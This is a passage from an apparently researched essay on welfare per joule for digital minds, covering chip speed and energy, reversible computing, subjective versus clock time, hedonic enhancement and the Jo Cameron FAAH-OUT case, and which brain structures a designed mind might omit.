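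An engineer can also speed up a mind by running the same chips at a higher clock rate, but this usually makes it less energy-efficient. A chip's power rises with the clock frequency and with the square of the voltage. Higher frequencies need higher voltages, so power rises roughly with the cube of frequency. Doubling the clock rate therefore takes about eight times the power, or four times the energy per operation.

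Real chips follow this rule only loosely. Liu and colleagues replayed recorded chat traffic and found that holding the clock near 750 megahertz, about half the maximum, cut energy use by about 47 per cent compared with the default setting, which keeps the clock near its peak. The cube rule would predict a saving of more than 70 per cent. Energy use rose again at very low clock rates, because a chip draws some power at any speed and a slower job keeps it on for longer. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of such measurements, reports a test in which limiting the chips' power cut a large language model's energy use by 22 to 24 per cent and its performance by only 5 to 8 per cent.

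The case for slowness is stronger for reversible computers, whose heat loss per operation rises with speed. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, works out the speed that costs least. Suppose there are *N* processors running at speed *s*, each costing *p* for hardware, and that energy and cooling for each cost *q* × *s*². The work done is *N* × *s*, so

**cost per unit of work = p/s + q × s.**

This cost is lowest when *s* = √(p/q), and half the budget then goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling. If hardware becomes four times cheaper, the best speed halves. Someone who cared only about joules would ignore the price of hardware and run each processor as slowly as possible, using more processors to make up the lost output. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes a company, Vaire Computing, that hopes to run AI this way.

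Leakage limits how much energy a reversible circuit can save by running more slowly. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), such a circuit loses energy when it switches and leaks energy while it waits, so each design has a most efficient speed above zero. To raise peak efficiency *N*-fold, engineers must lower that speed *N*-fold and increase the ratio of the circuit's leakage time to its switching time by a factor of *N*².

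Size is another reason to compute slowly. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) considers how much computing a ball of machinery can sustain when power must enter and heat must leave through its surface. The total rises with the square of the radius for ordinary computers and with the radius to the power 5/2 for reversible ones. Volume rises with the cube, so each cubic metre must do less as the machine grows, even if it is reversible. A reversible machine with 100 times the radius computes at a tenth of the rate per cubic metre.

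*Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) proposes a superconducting device that might weaken the link between speed and heat. The device swaps the two states of a bit and wastes the least energy at one particular high speed. The proposal covers only this operation, so it is far from a design for a computer that could run a mind.

A mind can also be too slow to be efficient, because it has to maintain its memory however slowly it thinks. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an emulation's speed halves the cost of computing but leaves the cost of memory about the same, so slowing down further eventually saves little money. Hanson used her figures to estimate the slowest speed worth running at, and his middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation that had run at that rate since the beginning of the universe would have lived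 about a year. His calculation is about money, and if the aim were to save energy, a memory that kept its contents without power would allow even lower speeds.

### What speed does buy

At the earlier estimate of 625 watts per mind, 625 kilowatts could run a thousand minds at human speed or one mind at a thousand times human speed. Total welfare per year is the same either way, but in the second case one individual gets all of it, which matters to people who care how much life each person has. Shulman and Bostrom point out that speed lets a digital mind turn extra wealth into extra years of life far more effectively than most humans can. The gain can go to an existing mind that is running slowly, so even people who see no value in creating additional happy people have a reason to count it.

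Speed also matters when time is short. If a civilisation had ten years left, a mind running at a thousand times human speed could live 10,000 subjective years, provided it had the energy, while a mind at a tenth of human speed would live one. Hanson makes a similar point about emulations that retire to very slow speeds, which costs them almost nothing but makes their lifespans depend on how long the society around them stays stable. A slow mind may get more subjective time from each joule, but it could lose its remaining energy in a war.

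Some parts of a good life would not speed up even if the mind did. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a human friend's five-second pause would feel like 83 minutes. Hanson calculates that emulations at this speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality. On a desire theory of welfare, a faster mind would not satisfy its desires about the outside world, such as seeing a forest grow back, any more often per calendar year.

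Emulations can run as fast as purpose-built minds, but enhanced humans cannot, because their neurons still take milliseconds to react. A purpose-built mind that needed a hundredth as many operations as an emulation for each subjective hour could run a hundred times faster on the same chips at the same power. That would raise its welfare per joule a hundredfold, but the whole gain comes from needing less computation, so counting both lower energy use and higher speed would count it twice.

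### Subjective time or clock time

All of this assumes that an hour of welfare means a subjective hour. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend that assumption in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that where the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length is what counts. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes their example of an uploaded person running a thousand times faster than the original brain, to whom the outside world seems slowed by the same factor. On their view, one clock second of pain for the upload is as bad as about 17 minutes of pain for a human.

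The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes this in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025). He separates how long a person believes an experience lasted from how long it felt. Mere belief can't matter much, because someone who has six minutes of pain and thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. So something about the feeling itself must make the difference, and Mogensen examines two theories of what that is.

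One theory compares the speed of a person's thoughts with the speed of outside events. It explains why people in accidents often report that time slowed down. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because thoughts are moving quickly alongside it. The fast thoughts might make the pain more intense, but they would not make it last longer.

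The other theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it fills more of them. Mogensen doubts that the number of frames matters in itself, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible and would have no frames to count. More frames might mean more pain if each were a brief burst with unconscious gaps in between, but only because packing the bursts closer together would fill more of the clock time with pain. If the bursts and gaps were equally long, closing the gaps would at most double the pain. A million-fold increase would require that people are normally conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives.

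Evidence from animals has the same difficulty. Biologists measure the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. This is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies, and about 15 for the leatherback turtle. If these rates measured subjective time, a flycatcher would experience 2.4 hours for each hour a human experiences, and a turtle would experience 15 minutes. Jason Schukraft, in a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, drew on this evidence, along with animal behaviour, neurology and human reports of altered time. He put the chance of morally relevant differences between species in subjective time at about 70 per cent. Mogensen's summary of his paper, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, suggests 10 to 30 per cent. He mostly accepts that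 rates of experience may vary but doubts that the variation matters. The flicker tests also measure something narrower than felt duration. People in danger often report that time slows, but Mogensen cites a 2007 experiment on people in frightening free fall that found no improvement in their ability to see rapid changes.

The most persuasive argument for subjective time concerns a simulated life. Suppose scientists record all of a woman's neural activity and later run it as a computer program, once over decades and once in under an hour. Every experience is the same in both runs, and neither feels shorter from the inside, so it seems that neither life can contain more pleasure or pain. Mogensen answers that we can say two lives feel the same only if we have a way of matching their moments. Matching them by clock time makes the lives differ, while matching them by subjective time assumes the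 conclusion. If any matching is allowed, a constant pain lasting one second would be indistinguishable from the same pain lasting two, and so equally bad. Defenders can also argue that the lives are equal because the computation is the same. Mogensen replies that abstract models of computation leave out time, which is a known weakness of those models, not evidence that time doesn't matter.

A reader of Mogensen's summary raised what may be the best objection to measuring welfare by clock time for minds on ordinary chips. Lowering a processor's clock rate lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals inside it, and a wait in which nothing happens seems no more relevant to welfare than a period of unconsciousness. Running the processor slowly is like pausing the program briefly after every step, and if someone paused the program for a year in the middle of a headache, few people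 would say that the mind had suffered a year-long headache. This makes subjective time the more plausible measure for such minds. The argument is weaker for reversible machines, where running slowly stretches out the switching itself and leaves no idle gap. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists the choice between the two measures as an open question.

### One mind at three speeds

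The table gives the welfare per kilowatt-hour of the mind that uses 625 watts at human speed, assuming that its subjective hours are exactly as good as a human's. The units are the same as before, so a human body scores 10. The last two columns each change one assumption. In one, energy per operation rises in proportion to speed, as in reversible computing, and the mind still uses 625 watts at human speed. In the other, the hardware is ordinary but welfare is counted by clock time.

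| Speed | Power on ordinary hardware | Welfare per calendar year | Welfare per kWh | Per kWh if losses rise with speed | Per kWh if clock time counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 62.5 W | 876 | 1.6 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 625 W | 8,760 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 625 kW | 8.76 million | 1.6 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

On ordinary hardware the mind gets 1.6 units per kilowatt-hour, or 0.44 per million joules, at every speed. The fast version has 10,000 times as much welfare per year as the slow one and uses 10,000 times the energy.

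Now suppose, for illustration, that memory draws a further 20 watts however fast the mind runs. On ordinary hardware, the slow mind's score falls to 1.2, while the fast mind's stays at 1.6 because it spreads memory's energy use over more hours of life. On the reversible machine, the slow mind's score falls from 16 to 3.8, and the highest score is 4.5, at about 0.18 of human speed.

Measuring welfare by clock time would favour slow minds much more strongly. If welfare does not depend on how much thinking a mind does, running the mind as slowly as possible produces the most welfare per unit of energy. The score would then be limited to 50 units per kilowatt-hour, five times the human body's, because memory would still use 20 watts when the mind had almost stopped thinking.

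## How much better each subjective hour could be

On ordinary chips, running a mind faster doesn't increase welfare per joule, so two minds that do the same amount of computing per subjective hour differ in efficiency only if one has better hours. The formula sets the value of an average waking hour for a present-day human at 1. Two of the paths Shulman and Bostrom list would raise that number. Hedonic skew gives a mind more of the good hours people already know, and hedonic range gives it better hours than any human has felt.

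In an invented example, each hour is rated from −10, the worst a human can feel, through 0 for neutral, to +10, the best. Suppose an ordinary person spends 10 per cent of waking hours at −4, 50 per cent at +1, 35 per cent at +3 and 5 per cent at +6. If each step on the scale adds the same amount of pleasure, the average waking hour is worth 1.45 points, which becomes the unit for comparing other hours. But the steps might not be even. If each one doubled the intensity, +10 would be 512 times as strong as +1. Pain might also weigh more than pleasure of the same strength.

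| Life | Even steps | Each step doubles intensity | Even steps, pain counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad hours replaced by +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Hours spread evenly from +4 to +8 | 4.1 | 18 | 9.2 |
| Every hour at +10 | 6.9 | 190 | 15 |
| Every hour at +13, beyond the human range | 9.0 | 1,500 | 20 |

All these figures are illustrative assumptions. With even steps, the best possible use of the human range gives a sevenfold gain, so hours hundreds of times as good would require either a steep scale or states far outside human experience. The last column is higher than the first because the ordinary life is worth only 0.65 points an hour when pain counts triple, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio. If the average human hour were worth nothing or less, "ten times as good as a human hour" would be meaningless.

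### Why human moods have room to improve

Natural selection favoured feelings that led to more descendants, whether or not they made the animal's life go well. Choices depend mostly on differences between feelings. A forager might come home with 5, 6 or 8 fruits. Pleasures of 5, 6 and 8 units would encourage extra effort, but so would pleasures of 0, 1 and 3, or a pain of 1, no feeling and a pleasure of 2. If strong feelings harm the animal in any way, such as by taking attention it needs for spotting predators, selection will favour a scheme with less feeling in total, even if it includes some pain.

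A designer could instead add the same amount of pleasure to every outcome without changing how the mind ranks its actions, unless the mind can decide how long a task or its own life lasts. In that case, the added pleasure gives it a reason to prolong whatever it is doing.

Shulman and Bostrom list several more specific limits on human enjoyment. Hunger regulates the pleasure of food, and libido regulates the pleasure of sex. Boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of anything repeated or constant. Boredom prompts animals to meet other needs, such as finding water after eating, but a digital mind could switch activities after a set time without any drop in mood. Pleasure from status is scarce because half of any group always ranks below the median, even if everyone's income or talents rise. A mind that took no pleasure in outranking others would avoid this limit.

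One argument that pleasure could exceed the human range starts from how much an animal stands to gain or lose each second. A few moments in a fire can end all its chances to reproduce, while no single meal or sex act matters nearly as much. Suppose that a person who stops eating dies after 30 days, or 90 missed meals. One meal then protects about a ninetieth of a life, and if it takes 20 minutes, each second of eating protects one part in 108,000. A fire that kills in ten seconds destroys a tenth of a life each second, about 11,000 times as much. If the intensity of a feeling corresponds to the strength of the behaviour it drives, natural selection would tend to make pains more intense per second than pleasures. Engineers could then make a mind whose pleasures were as strong as the worst human torments.

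The 11,000 does not estimate how much worse a burn feels than a meal feels good, because a pain only needs to be strong enough to override whatever else the animal wants to do, and extra intensity brings no advantage. Feeling is also less closely linked to behaviour for pleasure than for pain. Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* reviews experiments in which wanting changed without a matching change in enjoyment. People given traces of addictive drugs preferred solutions containing morphine to salt water but reported no extra pleasure. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system no longer tried to get sugar, but still made the facial expressions of pleasure when given it. Rats on amphetamines pressed a lever frantically for sugar pellets that they apparently enjoyed no more than before.

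Selection could have made animals chase food or mates harder without making the reward any more pleasant. Since nothing pushed human pleasure towards its maximum, there is plenty of room for improvement, but we can't infer how much from the evolutionary argument.

### How far an enhanced human could go

Pearce wants his gradients of bliss to be "information-sensitive", according to the EA Forum's *David Pearce*. Someone with this temperament would still prefer Mozart to Morrissey and notice when a plan was going badly.

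The blogger Scott Alexander puts numbers on the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the Far Out Initiative, a group inspired by Pearce. If normal human feeling runs from −50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy), Pearce thinks life would be just as meaningful between +50 and +150. The worst hour of the new life would then equal the best hour of the present one, so nearly all of the gain would come from feelings above the present human range. An enhanced human who stayed within the present range but never felt bad would have only the stretch from 0 to +50. If the smallest noticeable change in mood stayed the same, that person would have half as many distinguishable levels to guide decisions. This might matter little, since people also rely on beliefs and plans, but nobody has tested it.

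Ordinary good fortune will not produce such a life, because people adapt. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the comparison group at 3.8. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events such as talking with a friend. The paralysed group rated their happiness at 3.0, although accounts of the study often say they had returned to normal. In 2007, Richard Lucas used large British and German surveys that followed the same people for years, and found that lasting disability lowers life satisfaction for a long time.

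*The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project* distinguishes the treadmill, which is the process of adaptation, from the set point, which is the level to which a person returns. People often confuse the two. Pearce aims to move the set point and leave the treadmill working, so that a person adapts back to contentment or better.

Genes affect the set point. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2026), a manifesto on Pearce's website HedWeb, gives the usual estimate from twin and adoption studies that 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in wellbeing is heritable. This estimate concerns differences between people in present conditions, so it doesn't limit how much everyone's wellbeing could rise. Thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect, and scores built from the known ones account for only 5 to 10 per cent of the variation. Nobody carries all the favourable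 variants, so an engineer who knew them could perhaps produce a happier person than any alive today, but at present nobody knows them all.

### One woman without pain or anxiety

Enhancement enthusiasts point to Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, as an example of a shortcut. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes how doctors noticed her at 66, when she had a hand operation that normally causes considerable pain. She took only paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. Her hip replacement the year before had gone much the same way. She reported that cuts, burns and a broken wrist had been painless, and said she often smelled her skin burning before she noticed the injury.

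In heat tests on her hands and feet, Cameron was less sensitive than normal to painful temperatures. At 70 she scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire, and she also scored zero on a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers then searched the DNA of Cameron, her mother and her two children.

The researchers found that Cameron has an unusual combination of two genetic differences. One is a common variant of the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and reports some insensitivity to pain, though less than hers. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally. Cameron's blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of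 four unrelated people, and about three times as much of two related substances, as one would expect if her FAAH were working poorly.

In a follow-up study, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) tested the mechanism in cells. When they cut the same stretch of DNA out of one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells, the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. They also compared skin cells from Cameron with cells from four healthy women. At least 1,100 genes differed in activity by more than a factor of two. The gene for BDNF, a protein that researchers link to resistance to depression, was ten times as active in Cameron's cells. It is unknown whether the same is true in her brain.

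The cell work is good evidence that the deletion weakens FAAH, but much weaker evidence that weak FAAH explains her cheerfulness. With only one patient, researchers can't rule out her other genes, her upbringing or chance. Astral Codex Ten reports that a Twitter user found a few other people with the same pair of mutations in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and that none of them had unusual resistance to pain. Studies of rare pain mutations have gone wrong this way before. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* also used UK Biobank to check sodium-channel mutations that earlier research had blamed for pain disorders, and found no link with chronic pain or painkiller prescriptions.

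There is some evidence on the other side. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* describes a study of about 900 women having breast cancer surgery, in which those with two copies of the common variant were less sensitive to cold pain. But a FAAH-blocking drug failed to relieve knee arthritis pain in a clinical trial. An essay on the Qualia Computing blog discusses whether researchers should run a large controlled trial giving babies both, one or neither of Cameron's mutations. Such a trial would be far more informative than the existing evidence, but it would experiment on children who had not agreed to it.

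Even if the mutations explain everything about Cameron, her case supports only a modest figure. Both questionnaires measure distress and have a minimum score of zero, so a calm person and an ecstatic one would score the same. Her case is evidence that a person can lose most pain and anxiety and still hold down a job, marry and raise children, with some burns and mild forgetfulness as side effects. This corresponds to the life in the illustrative table in which mild hours replace bad ones, which is worth 1.3 times an ordinary life, or three times if pain is weighted heavily. There is no comparable case of a human whose normal mood runs from +4 to +8.

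### The price of changing a mind that already exists

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why a better mood might be harder or riskier to produce in a living human than in a mind designed to have it from the start. Brain surgery or drugs finely adjusted for each patient may be infeasible or expensive, at least in the near term. A radical change to someone's psychology could also destroy their identity or other features of human nature that people value.

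An emulation is much easier to modify than a biological brain. Its synapses are numbers in a file, so an engineer can change them without surgery and restore a backup if the result is bad. The engineer still has to know which numbers to change, and copying a brain in full detail does not explain how it produces a mood. Trial and error on copies would be quick, but a failed trial might leave a copy in misery, which is a moral objection to this method.

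The identity problem remains, because someone who becomes an emulation in order to go on living has as much to lose from a drastic edit as someone with a biological brain. Gradual change might help, just as people survive the large changes between the ages of 10 and 50. An emulation running at high speed could spread its changes over subjective decades within a few days of real time. But an edited embryo, like a purpose-built mind, has no earlier self to preserve. The same is true of a copied emulation that nobody intends as the continuation of anyone, although its designers may still want to keep it recognisably human.

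Better moods alone therefore give digital minds no advantage. A human body uses about 100 watts regardless of mood, so an enhanced human whose hours were 4.1 times as good as average would score 41 units per kilowatt-hour. The same improvement would raise the digital mind that uses 625 watts at human speed from 1.6 to 6.6 units. Designed minds have an advantage in quality only from improvements that are too dangerous, expensive or strange for humans to adopt.

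### How wide the range of intensity might be

The size of that advantage depends on how steeply the intensity of experience rises. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, argued in 2019 that the scales of pleasure and pain are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up the scale multiplies intensity instead of adding to it. Part of his evidence was a small online survey in which people named their most pleasurable and most painful experiences and estimated how many times as intense the top one in each category was as the second. Many reported a large gap, which fits a distribution in which a few experiences are far more intense than the rest. If intensity rose in small even steps, the top experience should be only slightly more intense than the second.

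The doubling column in the table is a version of this view, with a factor of two chosen for convenience. The survey only weakly supports any particular factor, because it relied on memory and because people who call one pain "ten times worse" than another may mean only that it was much worse. Still, anyone who has had both a stubbed toe and a kidney stone will find it hard to believe that the pains are a few equal steps apart.

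Psychologists have also compared good experiences with bad ones. Shriver cites a study by Randy Larsen in which people recorded their emotions and each day's events for 56 days, while independent raters judged how good or bad the events would be for an average person. On days when good and bad events balanced, people still reported more negative feeling than positive. Larsen and Zvjezdana Prizmic combined several such findings into a rough rule that bad feelings have 3.14 times the effect of good ones. The factor of three in the table follows that estimate. Part of the support for it was a claim by Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada that people flourish when they have more than 2.9 positive feelings for each negative one. But in 2013 Nicholas Brown, Alan Sokal and Harris Friedman showed that the mathematical model behind that number had no valid basis, and the journal withdrew the modelling.

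A ratio of this kind would not show that pains are three times as intense as pleasures. Larsen's data could mean that bad events produce stronger feelings, or that bad feelings influence a person's judgement of the day more than equally strong good ones. A designer could strengthen pleasure until it matches pain only if the first explanation is right.

The research group Rethink Priorities made the most systematic attempt to compare the intensity of experience across kinds of mind. It estimated *welfare ranges*, the gap between the best and worst states an animal can be in, with the human gap set at 1. The researchers assumed hedonism and searched the literature on 11 farmed species for about 90 traits that might bear on the capacity for pleasure and pain, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour. They converted the findings into numbers using several models, one of which used neuron counts,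 and adjusted the results for the chance that each species feels nothing. Their 2023 middle estimates were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.213 for octopuses, 0.071 for bees, 0.031 for shrimp and 0.002 for silkworms.

A laying hen eats about 15 watts' worth of feed, so on the middle estimate it has 2.2 times as much welfare capacity per joule as a human. A bee uses about 50 milliwatts in flight, its most demanding activity, and even at that rate it has 140 times as much per joule as a human. If these figures are right, evolution has already produced super-beneficiaries, including bees.

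The more likely explanation is that the method overestimates small animals' welfare ranges. Finding that bees show something like anxiety is evidence that they can feel bad, but very little evidence of how bad they can feel. The estimates are also extremely uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval for chickens of 0.002 to 0.869. They can't be extended to digital minds, because a programmer could write software that displays every trait on the list. They also measure only capacity for welfare, and an animal with a wide range may spend its whole life near the bottom of it.

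### If a good hour is one in which wants are satisfied

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, making each hour better looks very easy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. That desire is satisfied at every moment, without using any resources. Some theories exclude unreasonable desires, or count only those that the subject endorses and has feelings about. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could meet most such conditions by giving a mind ordinary desires, such as those for friendship and achievement, and supplying close equivalents in virtual reality.

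Making desires stronger than any human's is harder even to define. In the standard theory of rational choice, a number represents how much someone wants each outcome, and multiplying all of these numbers by ten changes none of their choices. A desire's strength therefore has meaning only relative to the same mind's other desires, and comparing two minds requires choosing a common scale. One method gives each mind equal influence, which rules out super-beneficiaries of this type but gives a digital thermostat as much influence as a person. Other methods use emotion or psychological complexity, and their results depend on how much weight each feature gets. The gain in welfare per hour could then be anything from nothing to a factor of millions, depending on the scale.

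### Would great pleasure cost more energy than great pain?

So far the comparison has assumed that a better hour takes no more energy than a worse one. That is roughly true of humans, but a machine made for extreme pleasure might need more computation than one in a neutral state. Shulman guessed that, "by symmetry", the most efficient pleasure machine and the most efficient pain machine would yield equal amounts per joule. He attributed the apparently greater intensity of pain in humans to evolution, since death reduces reproductive success far more than one sex act increases it, and he saw no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures. He also thought the symmetry held when judged by evidence such as people's choices and the number of neurons involved.

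If that is correct, we can estimate the room for improvement from the intensity of human pain. Human brains produce agony on about 20 watts, so similar hardware should be able to produce equally strong bliss on the same power. If the worst human pains are ten times as intense as the best human pleasures, engineers could make pleasures ten times as intense as today's best without using more energy.

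Knutsson's complaint that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure is applies to each step of this argument, including Shulman's evidence about neurons. To find out whether equal quantities of pleasure and pain need equal numbers of neurons, a researcher would first have to identify equal quantities, which requires a unit. Data about choices come from humans and other animals that exist now, and Knutsson asks how they could support a claim about machines that nobody has built. Any total of welfare also requires subtracting pain from pleasure, which again can't be done without a unit.

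He also distinguishes the amount of pleasure or pain from its intensity. The machine that produced the most pleasure per joule might produce a large amount of very mild pleasure, so H and D could be equal even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. This weakens the inference from human agony to superhuman bliss, because that inference is about the intensity of single states. He adds that pain machines might be easier to develop than pleasure machines, even if both were equally efficient once built.

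In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), Magnus Vinding criticises the evolutionary side of the argument but concludes that the premise about fitness mostly holds. He acknowledges that a powerful man might father dozens of children and so gain more fitness than an ordinary man loses by dying. But he argues that this takes continued effort, whereas death is a single event that ends every later opportunity.

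Vinding begins to doubt the argument at the next step. Perhaps people seek food and sex to relieve cravings, and not because pleasure is a positive good. If so, the best possible state may be one without cravings or disturbances, as the ancient Epicureans believed. He cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has often experienced unusually intense bliss but still maintains that pleasure as a positive "does not exist".

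If untroubled calm is the ceiling, an enhanced human with Cameron's temperament might already be near it, and a designed mind could use less energy per hour but could not have better hours than hers. Shriver's evidence counts against the simplest version of this Epicurean view, that pleasure is nothing but the absence of pain. Different parts of the brain control pleasure and the unpleasantness of pain, and damage to one small region, the ventral pallidum, takes away the ability to feel pleasure. A defender of the view can answer that a separate brain mechanism might produce a feeling that is still no better than calm. But most people would say that the best day of their lives was better than a calm afternoon, and a few meditators' reports are not strong enough evidence to reject that judgment.

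Vinding's main reply is moral. He argues that even if the greatest pleasure is exactly as intense as the greatest suffering, it doesn't follow that the pleasure can make up for the suffering. In his view, an absence of happiness harms nobody, while suffering is urgent for the one who has it. Someone who accepts this may agree with everything Shulman believes about machines and still see little reason to build them. This objection applies to how people would use an estimate of H, not to the estimate itself.

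He adds that strong suffering has helped animals compete, and that it might also be useful to people designing minds for a competitive economy. A purpose-built mind could have better hours than any human, but its makers might give it worse ones if fear made it work harder.

Of these arguments, the one for hedonic skew holds up best. It requires only more hours as good as the best that people have already had, and Cameron's life gives some support to its mildest form. With even steps, the gain is at most about sevenfold on the assumed mix of hours, and enhanced humans and emulations could share much of it. The case for hedonic range is weaker. Human pleasure very likely falls short of what is possible, since evolution did not select for maximum pleasure, but neither the evolutionary argument nor the welfare-range studies establish by how much. Assuming that H and D are equal is a fair starting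 guess for someone with no information about either, but it doesn't determine how large H is. Any estimate that a designed mind's hours would be more than about seven times as good therefore rests on an assumption about how intensity scales, and the steepest assumptions produce nearly all of the very large totals.

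## Mind size and the parts of a human mind that could be left out

Besides feeling things, a human brain keeps a body alive, moves it around and steers it towards food, safety and mates. *Legacy structure* is any part of a mind that evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but that may add nothing to the mind's welfare. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could leave it out, and if an hour of experience then took less computation, each joule would produce more hours of experience. The gain depends on how much of a human brain is legacy structure, and also on size, since the best mind to build might be much smaller or larger than a human one.

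### What the brain spends its energy on

The brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy on effortful tasks than at rest, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). A resting brain still daydreams, remembers and plans, and keeps track of temperature, blood sugar, heartbeat and breathing. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the review, suspects that most of this baseline energy goes on predicting what the body will need next. If he is right, a mind with no body could leave out much of what a brain does. But nobody knows how the baseline is divided among these activities, and some of it supports daydreams, which can be pleasant or miserable, so it would be a mistake to treat 95 per cent of the brain's energy as overhead.

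Anaesthesia offers another way to divide the brain's energy budget. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) reports that the brain's fuel use falls by about 45 per cent when a person loses consciousness under an anaesthetic. The remaining 55 per cent is therefore not enough for experience, though it could still be necessary.

Most of the brain's energy goes to communication. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* estimates that signalling uses about four times as much energy as everything else, with synapses using the most. Quanta Magazine's article attributes at least half of the brain's energy use to maintaining the voltage across neurons' membranes. The two figures probably overlap, because a neuron has to restore its voltage after each signal, and that energy could be counted in either category.

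A digital mind has no membranes, but it still uses energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. Leaving out part of a mind would therefore save energy mainly because data would no longer have to move to and from that part.

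The brain is also energy-efficient at the jobs it does. Neurons fire about four times a second on average, 50 to 60 times less often than the rate that would carry the most information, and about 80 per cent of the signals that reach a synapse go no further. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explains that evolution favoured the most information per unit of energy. A designer is therefore unlikely to save much energy by making the brain do the same jobs more efficiently, so large savings would have to come from dropping whole jobs.

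### The cerebellum, the cortex and the rest

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to control movement. According to *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009), the human brain has 86 billion neurons, of which 69 billion are in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. But the cerebellum makes up 10 per cent of the brain's mass, while the cortex and its wiring make up 82 per cent. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone really knows the total number of neurons. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure and the counting method, which he had helped to develop.

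By Herculano-Houzel's averages across six species of rodents and primates, a cortical neuron uses nearly twenty times as much energy as a cerebellar one. Applied to human neuron counts, these averages imply that the cerebellum uses about 13 per cent of the brain's energy, though it has 80 per cent of the neurons. The cortex uses about 51 per cent, which leaves roughly a third for the wiring and the deeper structures.

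The cerebellum's share of the computation in an emulation would depend on how the program updates synapses. With the simplest neuron model, simulating 86 billion neurons takes between 3.4 × 10¹⁴ and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, four-fifths of them for the cerebellum. In an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, the synapses add only about 10¹⁴, so dropping the cerebellum would save 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. If the program instead updates every synapse at fixed time steps, the synapses need 10¹⁸ operations a second, far more than the neurons. Most synapses are in the cortex, so dropping the cerebellum would then save very little.

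### What people live without

Shulman and Bostrom use sight as their example. Much of the cortex processes high-resolution images, yet they observe that people with blurred vision or no sight appear to be just as aware and to matter just as much morally as anyone else. They give no measurements, but anatomists commonly estimate that about a quarter of the human cortex deals mainly with vision, which would account for about 13 per cent of the brain's energy use.

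But blind people still have a visual cortex, and in those who lose their sight early, it takes on touch, hearing and language. In 1990 Claude Veraart and colleagues found that it used an unusually large amount of glucose in people blind from early life and a reduced amount in people who went blind later. Blindness is therefore good evidence that a life can go well without sight, but much weaker evidence that it can go well without a visual cortex.

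Cerebellar loss is a more direct test, and the results are worse. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes outcomes in people born without a cerebellum that range from early death to varying degrees of movement difficulty. Few such patients survive, the data on them conflict, and many have remnants of cerebellar tissue. *Small but Mighty*, a 2024 review of myths about the cerebellum, links it to thinking as well as movement, partly because its side regions expanded in evolution together with the association areas of the cortex, which handle complex thought. According to *Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome Presented as Severe Borderline Personality Disorder*, damage to the cerebellum can also blunt feelings or remove inhibitions, although some studies of people injured later in life found only minor changes. An engineer who left out the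 cerebellum on the assumption that it only controls movement might therefore blunt the feelings that the mind was built to have.

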